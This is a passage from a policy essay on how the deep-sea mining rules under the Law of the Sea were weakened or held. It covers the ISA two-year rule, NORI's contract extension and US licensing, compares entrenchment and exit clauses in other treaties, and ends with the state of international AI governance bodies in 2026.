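Nobody has used the first route. States have not amended either treaty since 1994, and the draft mining regulations have become stricter on at least one point. In March 2025 delegates agreed that the regulations should guard against "harmful effects" on the marine environment, not only "serious harm", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a detailed record by IISD's reporting service.

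### The two-year rule

The Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus, so one member can delay them indefinitely. Section 1, paragraph 15, of the 1994 annex limits how much this can harm a company that is ready to mine.

1. A state whose company intends to apply for a plan of work for mining asks the Council to finish the regulations.
2. The Council must adopt them within two years of the request.
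3. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work.

In the third step, the Council would rely on any regulations it had adopted provisionally. If there were none, it would apply the general norms of the Convention, the principles in the annex and the principle of non-discrimination among contractors.

The 1982 text also had a time limit, but a weaker one. Article 162 gave the Council three years to adopt rules for minerals other than nodules once a member asked for them. The 1994 Agreement added a consequence for missing the deadline, which the 1982 text lacked.

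Approving an application before regulations exist would leave the Authority without many of its controls. The general duty to protect the marine environment and the applicant's duty to submit an environmental assessment would still apply, but there would be no agreed royalty rate, no inspectors and no numerical limits on noise or sediment. The Council would have to settle these matters with each applicant separately or leave them until later.

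Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the Council can refuse an application at the third step. Some read "shall" as governing both "consider" and "provisionally approve", so the Council must approve any pending application. Others argue that a duty to consider an application would be pointless if the answer were always yes. The treaty paragraph also does not specify what happens to a provisional approval once the regulations exist.

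### Nauru's request

In June 2021 Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, became the first leader to invoke the rule, on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary of The Metals Company. The two years ended on 9 July 2023 with the regulations unfinished.

In March 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. In July, after the deadline had passed, it said it aimed to adopt them in 2025 and agreed that if an application arrived first, it would discuss how to handle it at its next meeting. The Council strongly preferred to have regulations before mining began, but these decisions did not settle what paragraph 15 means.

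The Council has not had to settle this question because nobody has yet applied to the Authority for approval of a plan of work to mine. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to the United States instead. In July 2026 Nauru, which the Authority now lists as Naoero, complained that it had triggered the provision five years earlier to speed up the regulations and that there was still no clear deadline for adopting them.

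The rule has therefore produced neither regulations nor a mine. It has still weakened the Council's legal position, because the Council can no longer be sure of finishing the regulations before it has to decide on an application. Paragraph 15 refers to "an application" without limiting it to the state that made the request, so a company sponsored by another state could arguably rely on the missed deadline too.

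### The mining rules in July 2026

The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026 and worked through the third revision of a consolidated draft. Delegates made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies. They also moved closer to agreement on "effective control", the disputed link between a company and its sponsoring state, by treating it as a question of fact.

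Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation organisation, as saying that the Authority would not adopt the mining regulations in 2026. Members had not agreed on how to share the financial benefits, whether the regulations cover only nodules, or whether the technical standards must be ready at the same time as the regulations. The Council resumes work in March 2027.

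The Council also failed to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to advise on help for developing countries that mine the same metals on land. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, pointed delegates to a study estimating that land-based producers could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining. That is far more than the Authority would earn in that year, so if the estimate is roughly right, the economic assistance fund could not cover the losses even with all of the Authority's income.

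The delay also affects contractors. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission, Sissel Eriksen, reported that many had spent much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the missing regulations.

### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI's fifteen-year exploration contract began in 2011 and was due to end in 2026. The 1994 annex allows extensions of up to five years each and gives the Council little freedom to refuse one. An extension "shall be approved" if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining.

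The Commission found that NORI met the test, and on 20 July 2026 the Council extended the contract. The Council approved extensions for a German and a Chinese contractor in the same terms the same day.

The objection to the NORI decision was that a sister company, The Metals Company USA, was applying to the American government to mine many of the same blocks of seabed. The group's readiness to seek an American permit made it harder to show that NORI could not finish preparing under its contract with the Authority. Greenpeace also questioned NORI's good faith, saying that data collected under that contract had informed the American application. In NORI's favour, the missing regulations were beyond its control, and that reason would be enough under the Commission's approach. NORI could have applied without the regulations under paragraph 15, but it would have had to test a rule whose meaning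 was unsettled.

France, Germany and several other members said that the extension did not prejudge a separate inquiry into whether contractors were complying with their obligations. The Council had asked for the inquiry in July 2025, after The Metals Company turned to the United States. In January 2026 the Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to 21 contractors asking about anything that might put them in breach. All of them replied that they had nothing to report, and two added that they considered the request unlawful.

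In May 2026 NORI and a second subsidiary of The Metals Company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber allowed it to continue, but told the Authority to explain the procedure to the two companies and respect their right to due process. The Council then gave the Commission until the end of its second 2027 session to provide that information. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*, a legal commentary, notes that the full report had been due at the July 2026 session, where NORI's extension also came up. The Council therefore had to decide on the extension before it knew the result of the inquiry.

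### Influence from inside

Members have made less direct use of the 1994 Agreement's chambers and voting thresholds than their complexity suggests. According to *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a study by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, members have never put a regulatory, policy or contract question to a vote and instead negotiate until nobody objects. The blocking powers still affect the bargaining, because each delegation knows how a vote would probably end.

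The Authority leaves much of the detail to its Legal and Technical Commission, which has grown from the 15 members set by the Convention to 41. The Commission meets in private, which can protect its experts from political pressure, and publishes only brief reports. The Authority does not publish its contracts, and U4 found that in many cases even the Council, which is supposed to supervise contractors, does not see information about their performance.

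The evidence on conflicts of interest consists mostly of overlapping roles:

- The Convention bars Commission members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but some members have been employees of contractors, with no apparent consequences.
- In 2022 the President of the Council was also the head of an exploration contractor.
- In 2020 one country chaired the Assembly, the Council and the Commission at the same session in which it sponsored an application for a contract.
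- In 2025 nine countries sat on the Assembly, the Council, the Commission and the Finance Committee while holding or sponsoring contracts.

These overlaps do not show that any particular decision would have gone differently without them. U4 chose not to assess the more serious press allegations, which include bribery and misuse of funds. The Authority's Secretariat has denied misconduct, and no independent body has investigated.

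The Authority also depends on the companies for most of what it knows. It has no inspectors yet, and contractors report on their own compliance. The main environmental safeguard that the 1994 Agreement added, the environmental assessment, depends on the quality of the company's studies. Eriksen told the Council that most contractors carry out their plans satisfactorily, but that many need to explain better how their studies will support an impact assessment. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists, warned that the intensity of seabed sampling varies so much between contractors that the record of the seabed's condition before mining may have large gaps.

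Most of this is hard to classify as a reversal. The Convention itself made states both regulators and sponsors, and the Authority never had strong conflict-of-interest rules that it later dropped. Two provisions come closer, because members have left them largely unenforced without changing the wording. One bans Commission members from having financial interests in seabed mining. The other, Article 154, requires the Assembly to review the whole regime every five years. Six reviews should have taken place by the end of 2024, but the Assembly has completed only one, in 2016–2017.

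In July 2026 about twenty states and the African Group wanted to start the second review. China, Japan, India and Russia objected that it would take time and money from the mining regulations, and the Assembly postponed the question to 2027. States with mining interests were on both sides, so the objections may not have been an attempt to avoid scrutiny. All four objectors were among the investors registered before the Convention took effect, but so was France, which supported the review. Germany, whose contract the Council had just extended, also supported it.

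U4 proposes remedies that mostly need no change to the treaties. The Authority could publish contracts and performance reports, admit observers to the Commission's meetings except for confidential items, and keep public registers of members' interests and of the people who ultimately own each contractor. Anyone moving between the Authority's staff and a contractor would have to wait at least a year. A trained enforcement division and an independent ombudsperson would deal with breaches and complaints.

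Members have taken up parts of this agenda. In July 2026 they discussed a draft policy to protect whistle-blowers, and the Assembly asked the Secretariat to look into using the UN's auditors. At the same session, however, the Council negotiated its decision on the Commission's reports in private and adopted it in the closing plenary without prior public discussion.

Low participation makes reform harder. Only 85 of the Authority's 172 members sent representatives to the July 2026 Assembly, and 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions. The Authority is eventually supposed to fund itself from mining revenue, so states that no longer want to pay for it have a financial reason to let mining begin.

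### Licences under American law

The United States has never joined the Convention, which the Senate did not approve, and its 1980 Act for licensing seabed mining remained in force. In Executive Order 14285 of 24 April 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to speed up licensing under the Act in areas beyond national jurisdiction, as well as in American waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles licensing under the Act.

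Under the Act, an exploration licence covers surveys, environmental studies and limited sampling or test mining, while large-scale mining requires a commercial recovery permit. Until recently a company had to obtain the licence before it could apply for the permit. A rule that NOAA issued in January 2026 allows companies to apply for both at once, which will almost certainly shorten the process, according to *US moves to reduce deep-sea mining permit times under new NOAA rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. NOAA's overview, *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, shows that as of July 2026 the only licences in force were two that Lockheed Martin had held since 1984, and that no company held a recovery permit.

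The Metals Company USA has two applications under way, and news reports easily confuse them.

| | USA A | USA B |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Exploration licence and recovery permit together | Exploration licence only |
| Stage reached | Public notice on 19 August 2026, hearing on 13 October | Certified by NOAA |
| What is pending | NOAA's decision, which the company expects by mid-December 2026 | NOAA's decision on the licence, and a lawsuit over the certification |

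Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application* puts the USA B area at about 122,000 square kilometres, with an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules. Certification does not itself grant the licence. On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA over the certification. The Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their procedural argument that the Act entitles the public to examine the application material and that NOAA released none of it, including the studies of environmental effects.

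USA A is the application that could lead to mining. In August 2026 NOAA gave notice that the application contained all the information the Act requires, and it invited comments for 60 days. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* quotes Gerard Barron, chief executive of The Metals Company, as saying that the agency treats the comment period as a condition for certification. The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December. If NOAA grants the recovery permit, it will be the first under the 1980 Act.

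Other companies are following. Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp.'s exploration application had passed an early check in June. The two leases that the American government auctioned on 19 November 2026 are a separate matter because they cover seabed under American jurisdiction off American Samoa.

An American licence to mine in the Area would affect all three kinds of safeguard. The Authority would lose control over who mines and on what terms, and American environmental standards would replace its own. The clearest damage would be to the reserved areas, which the 1994 Agreement had kept for the Enterprise and developing states. Applications under American law overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of them.

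State sponsorship also offers less protection than it seems to. Greenpeace International says that NORI will pay Nauru if The Metals Company USA mines under an American permit. Nauru would then profit from mining outside the system in which it is supposed to supervise the company.

The American government argues that the Convention's mining regime is a contract that binds only its parties, so mining remains a freedom of the high seas for everyone else. In July 2026 it also told the Council that it had so far only announced that it had received applications, and that this did not amount to approving them. Most members of the Authority maintain that any mining in the Area without the Authority's approval is unlawful. Their argument is strongest if the ban on appropriating the Area has become customary law, which would also bind the United States.

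Carvalho put that question to the Assembly in a draft request for an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The draft also asked how far members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area without authorisation. The second point may matter more in practice, because although an opinion could not stop an American company, the company might need ships, refineries or customers in states bound by the Convention. China and Russia supported a request in principle. Many others thought the questions were not ready, and the Assembly left them for further work before its 2027 session.

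This route would have been open to the United States under the 1982 text as well. The 1994 Agreement was meant to make it unattractive by bringing the United States in, but it has failed to do so. The Council still has a place for the United States, since the Assembly elected Italy to a consumer seat in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States became a member.

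### Why no mining has begun

No company has started commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, as Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) noted in November, and the Authority has never approved any. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or a precautionary pause, compared with the 40 that U4 counted in 2025. In December 2025 Norway postponed plans to open part of the Arctic seabed to mining.

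This is weak evidence that the Authority's controls work, because mining has never been clearly profitable. Companies abandoned the nodules in the 1980s for commercial reasons, and some analysts still doubt that seabed mining can pay. If metal prices or American subsidies made it clearly profitable, the controls would be seriously tested for the first time.

In such a test, the states that want a pause would find it much easier to block the regulations than to block a mine. Any one of them on the Council can prevent consensus on the regulations. But a company could then apply under paragraph 15, and if the Commission recommended its plan of work, two votes in a four-member chamber would be enough to stop the Council from rejecting it. France and Germany, which both support a pause, will hold two of the four investor seats in 2027, but the other two investors could still prevent a rejection.

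## Treaty clauses meant to prevent later weakening, and how they have worked

Nobody has tried to amend the seabed mining rules since 1994, so the Authority's history cannot show whether an amendment clause stops states that want to weaken a treaty in force, but other treaties give better evidence.

Drafters can entrench a treaty provision by requiring more states to agree to a change, imposing a waiting period, or setting a condition that states must meet first. A quick procedure for tightening rules and a penalty for staying outside the treaty serve the same purpose, though neither is entrenchment in the strict sense.

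Locking every clause would be a mistake, because states often accept a duty only if they can adjust it later. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, studied a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She found that clauses on duration, escape, withdrawal and disputes vary with the problem the parties face. States that are unsure how an agreement will turn out tend to limit its duration or include a way to suspend a duty. The sample contains only treaties that states concluded, and the study measured what they wrote, so it cannot show how long a protection lasts once someone wants to remove it.

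### A locked ban on mining in Antarctica

In June 1988 the states that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 adopted a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict controls. *Death of a Treaty*, a law review article from the time, describes how France and Australia halted the convention by refusing to ratify it and calling for a permanent ban on mining. Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In October 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states instead adopted a protocol that banned mining.

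Here, as in the seabed episode, governments that disliked a treaty's mining rules replaced them before the treaty took effect. But Australia and France wanted stricter rules and got them, so holdouts do not always weaken a treaty.

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* bans any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Article 25 sets out how states could lift the ban. That depends mainly on the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote at Antarctic meetings. There were 26 of them when the Protocol was adopted.

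1. Until January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, every Consultative Party must agree to any change.
2. After that, any Consultative Party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, which must include three quarters of the original 26, or 20 states.
3. The amendment takes effect once three quarters of the Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 originals.
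4. The ban continues in any case until a binding legal regime for mining is in force.
5. If an amendment to the ban has not taken effect three years after the conference adopted it, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later.

Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto after 2048. The Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) reported a ban "for the next 50 years". *The Madrid Protocol*, by the Australian Antarctic Program, calls this a common misconception, because the ban has no end date and only the procedure for changing it becomes looser.

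The United States made an exit clause a condition of signing the ban on Antarctic mining, a committee of the US House of Representatives later explained, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*. After talks in spring 1991, the American chief delegate, Curtis Bohlen, told reporters, "It is not a permanent ban", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground* (1991). President Bush accepted the final wording because it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations", according to a statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991).

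The United States won less in 1991 than it did on the seabed. The concession it won affected how states could later change the mining ban but left the ban itself intact. The Protocol has no general withdrawal clause, so a state that wants to mine must first persuade 19 of the other original states to vote for an amendment, and then wait before it can leave. If a review conference adopted an amendment in 2049, no state could leave before 2054.

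The unanimity rule that protects the ban also lets a single government hold up new protections. States finished the Protocol's annex on liability for environmental emergencies in June 2005, but it has still not taken effect because every state that was a Consultative Party at the time must accept it.

The parties reaffirmed the Antarctic mining ban in 2016 and nobody has formally proposed lifting it, but mining under the ice would be extremely expensive. Like the Seabed Authority's controls, the clause has not yet been tested by a state that expects to make money by breaking it.

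### Tightening the ozone rules without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. Parties can add a new chemical only by amendment, which binds just the states that ratify it. For chemicals already listed, Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" the limits and the timetable, and an adjustment binds every party without ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries.

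The adjustment procedure is quick. The parties agreed on a set of adjustments in September 1997, and *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* bases them on the scientific assessments that the Protocol requires. The UN's notice, *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), gives 5 June 1998 as the date of entry into force, less than nine months later. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2024) reproduces a change that went through a slower procedure, in which each state had to decide for itself whether to accept it. Kigali needed this procedure because it brought a new family of chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons, under control.

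Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol does not limit adjustments to stricter rules. In 2018 the parties used it to allow small continued uses of one group of chemicals, for example in servicing old fire-protection equipment. Nearly all adjustments have sped up the cuts, because the science supported faster action and substitutes became cheaper. The clause is therefore better described as a fast way to change the rules than as a safeguard against weakening them.

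Because the limits are easy to tighten, states might have been reluctant to join and accept future limits they could not yet see. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) counters this by requiring parties to ban trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and certain products containing them. A non-party can avoid the ban by showing that it complies with the limits anyway.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to make each country better off inside than outside, given what the others do, because no higher authority will enforce it. The book draws on a list of some 300 environmental treaties. Most environmental treaties do not achieve this when every country gains from the others' restraint. Barrett's leading exception is the Montreal Protocol.

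In a hypothetical example, ten identical countries each decide whether to join a treaty that requires them to cut emissions. Making the cut leaves a country 3 units worse off but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. Joining therefore leaves each country 2 units worse off than staying out, whatever the others do, so none joins.

Suppose members also ban trade with outsiders, and each country loses 0.5 for every country it can no longer trade with. If six of the other nine have joined, the tenth country loses 3 by staying out. By joining, it loses 2 on emissions and 1.5 on trade with the remaining three outsiders, so it stays out. If seven have joined, it loses 3.5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins. The ban therefore keeps countries out until seven have joined, after which each new member makes joining more attractive for the rest.

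The treaty therefore needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol ensured this by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. Every UN member state is now a party. The trade ban explains only part of this, because from 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' costs of compliance.

### One vote against an amendment to the chemical weapons ban

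The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. Article XV requires at least a third of them, or 65, to support holding a conference on an amendment. The conference can adopt the amendment only if a majority of all parties, or at least 97, vote in favour and none votes against. The amendment binds all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

The parties have never amended the main text, and no one has seriously proposed weakening it. The clause may have deterred such proposals, or it may not have been needed. Its effect on attempts to strengthen the Convention is easier to see, because supporters have had to find other ways to strengthen it.

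Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. If the Executive Council recommends such a change and no party objects within 90 days, it counts as approved. If a party objects, the full Conference decides, and a two-thirds majority is enough. This procedure cannot be used to change some parts, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory. In 2019 the parties updated the list of controlled chemicals for the first time, according to China Daily. One of the two proposals came from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia, so both sides of a bitter dispute over nerve agents could see something to gain.

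Parties can also change how a treaty works by deciding how to apply its existing text. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention authorised the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements it, to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) gives the result as 82 to 24, above the two-thirds needed. Had supporters proposed the same power as an amendment, any one of the 24 could have blocked it. Opponents saw the decision as an amendment in disguise, and the complaint has some force, since the Convention's text does not expressly give the organisation this role.

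The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some chemicals for policing. At a later session, the parties voted for an "understanding" that this exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as The Trench's *OPCW* reports. This made the Convention's practical meaning stricter without changing its text.

Both decisions relied on a gap in the single-objection rule, which protects the treaty's wording but leaves its interpretation to an ordinary vote. If two thirds of those voting can narrow an exception by interpretation, a different two thirds could widen one. The rule also cannot prevent breaches. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the organisation's investigators have since held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks.

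### How one member emptied the World Trade Organization's appeal court

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel rules on a trade dispute, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. Three of its seven members hear each appeal. The drafters protected its rulings unusually well by having each one take effect unless all WTO members, including the winner, agree to reject it. The losing country therefore cannot block a ruling.

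The appointment of judges had no such protection. Appointments need consensus, so any member can block one. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members* (2020). Two terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, and the court could no longer hear new cases. The last judge left in late 2020.

The American government complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, for example by missing its deadlines, reviewing facts and treating its own earlier rulings as binding. Some other members share some of this criticism. But the treaty provides that "Vacancies shall be filled as they arise", which some members argue obliges everyone to cooperate. The clause doesn't specify who must act or a procedure to use if they don't, so it has had no effect. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132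 members, starting the selection process. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports.

The negotiators made it almost impossible to reject a judgment but left it easy for the appeals court to have no judges. A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act.

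Among these treaties, this is the clearest case of a working safeguard being reversed. The WTO's members have not amended the dispute rules. Doing so would also have required consensus, so the high threshold for amendment protected a text that one government had already made ineffective.

In April 2020 the European Union and eighteen other members set up a partial substitute, an interim arrangement for sending appeals between them to arbitration. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, a study of disputes from 2020 to 2022, notes that everyone else's appeals go "to the void", but it found too few cases to draw firm conclusions. The arrangement does not cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined. Several trade lawyers have proposed appointing judges by a majority vote in the WTO's General Council. Members have been unwilling, partly because most value their ability to block decisions.

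The WTO lacked a default rule for what happens when members cannot agree. The Appellate Body had written one for itself that let departing judges finish cases they had begun, but the United States also objected to that, arguing that only the members could extend a judge's term. The 1994 Agreement has a default for a deadlocked Council, the two-year rule on mining regulations, but it favours the company that wants to mine.

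### Turning a public satellite network into a company

In 1971 eighty-five countries agreed to form INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Katkin, a legal scholar who studied its privatisation, describes its task as making international telecommunications available to every nation. Private satellites and undersea cables competed with it from the late 1980s, and in 2000 the US Congress passed a law requiring its privatisation. The member states approved the necessary treaty changes in November 2000, and in July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to a new company, Intelsat. The treaty changes did not formally take effect until 2004, more than three years after the transfer.

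The member states tried to keep the public purpose by retaining a small intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, and having the company sign a contract, the Public Services Agreement. Under the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, ITSO's main purpose is to ensure, through this contract, that the company keeps to core principles, including global coverage, access without discrimination and service to countries that depend on the network.

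When a company owes a duty under a contract, what happens to the company can put that duty at risk. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in the United States in 2020, and the satellite operator SES bought it in July 2025. The agenda for a 2026 ITSO meeting included a legal analysis of whether American bankruptcy law allows a company to reject the Public Services Agreement altogether, a question that would not arise if the duty were written into a treaty between states.

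ITSO also depends on the company for its money. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) lists what the organization needs to settle with SES: multi-year funding, the costs of any future dispute with the company, debts from the bankruptcy period, and current expenses that Intelsat refuses to pay. ITSO is in a weak position to bring a case against the company because it must ask the company to fund it.

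The states did keep one asset, the rights to the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the company uses. ITSO calls these the parties' "common heritage" (the phrase has nothing to do with the seabed principle). According to ITSO, under an amendment in force since January 2017, if the company goes bankrupt or gives up these frequencies, governments may let only firms that have signed a public services agreement use them. This protection does not depend on the company's goodwill or solvency, because any successor needs the frequencies to operate. The members added it sixteen years after the conversion, when they had much less left to bargain with.

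INTELSAT's conversion was arguably reasonable, since competitors were by then supplying much of what it had been set up to provide. But the states gave up direct control before looking for ways to enforce the public duties. ITSO still has 149 member states.

### Inspections that became stricter

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections, known as safeguards, originally focused on material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection.

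The IAEA's Board of Governors responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could already demand special inspections at undeclared places, a step that required no new consent. In May 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, which grants powers beyond those in the existing agreements. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take environmental samples that reveal traces of undeclared work.

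The Additional Protocol uses a legal technique close to that of the 1994 Agreement. It is a separate instrument that leaves the older agreement's text unchanged and prevails wherever the two conflict. States used it to make the rules stricter within a few years of the General Assembly using a similar method to remove obligations from seabed miners. The method can tighten or loosen rules, depending on what the participants want and what has recently frightened them.

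The weak point of the Additional Protocol was that each state decides whether to accept it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but the states that cause the most concern can decline. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 under a separate nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. Because Iran had never ratified the Protocol, it could treat the stricter inspections as a concession it could withdraw when relations broke down.

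### New treaties, departures and states that never join

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, whatever its amendment rules, so no clause can stop them from replacing it together. If only some of them adopt a new treaty, they still owe their old duties to the parties that refuse. An entrenched clause therefore sets how many states must agree to a change, and in the Antarctic case these include all 26 original Consultative Parties.

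Leaving a treaty is usually much easier than amending it. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. The total overstates how often states abandon a commitment, because it includes routine cases such as a state leaving an old labour convention after accepting the revised version. Withdrawals are few compared with ratifications, but Helfer concluded that they are a regular part of treaty practice. States also threaten to leave to obtain changes, and some leave and rejoin on better terms. An easy exit can persuade hesitant governments to join or to accept deeper duties.

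The table compares the formal terms of exit with what a state outside the treaty gives up.

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic environmental protocol | Two years' notice, and only after an amendment to the ban has stalled | A newcomer cannot gain a vote at Antarctic meetings |
| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after four years under its limits | Trade with parties in the controlled chemicals |
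| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events | Trade with parties in the more dangerous listed chemicals |
| WTO agreements | Six months' notice | Guaranteed access to members' markets |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most IAEA safeguards | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Most civil nuclear trade |
| Law of the Sea Convention | One year's notice | Mining contracts from the Authority and a seat on its Council |

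Notice periods and requirements to give reasons only delay a government that is determined to leave a treaty. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Locked clauses and single-objection rules do not bind a state that has left, and they can encourage departure, since a government that cannot change a rule can escape it only by leaving. That risk was part of the American case for the Antarctic exit clause.

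Trade limits are the only device here that penalizes both states that leave and states that never join. They work only while members enforce them, and enforcing them against a large outsider can mean losing valuable trade. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology refused to supply states without full IAEA safeguards. In 2008, at American urging, they made an exception for India, whose market many of them wanted. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the United States and the European Community, the largest producers of the chemicals it controlled, were members from the start.

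## How far the seabed case applies to AI

Premise 5 is that an AI oversight body would be in the same position as the seabed treaty. The states with seabed mining technology stayed out of the treaty until the others agreed to new terms. Premise 5 therefore holds only if the states that host the leading AI companies could bargain in the same way and would use that power against important safeguards.

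### International AI governance in December 2026

No international body has the power to set, check or enforce rules on advanced AI. The UN has created two bodies to study and discuss the subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member, met for the first time that month in Geneva and will meet again in New York in May 2027. As the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out, universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

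Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules, and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026.

China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states agreed to establish when they signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but the United States did not. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation had 38 founding members by November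 and that China was the first to approve the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

According to Magliveras, WAICO's functions include building members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and coordinating rules and technical standards, all for civilian AI only. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes a stronger version with authority to monitor compliance, but monitoring is not among the functions in the signed agreement, so WAICO is not an AI oversight body.

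The United States and China have also talked directly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under President Trump in September 2026, while he was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled another AI dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026).

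Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Neither has published a binding text.

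### The kinds of body that people have proposed

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new institutions, including scientific panels and emergency-response boards. Most of the proposals for an AI oversight body take one of four forms:

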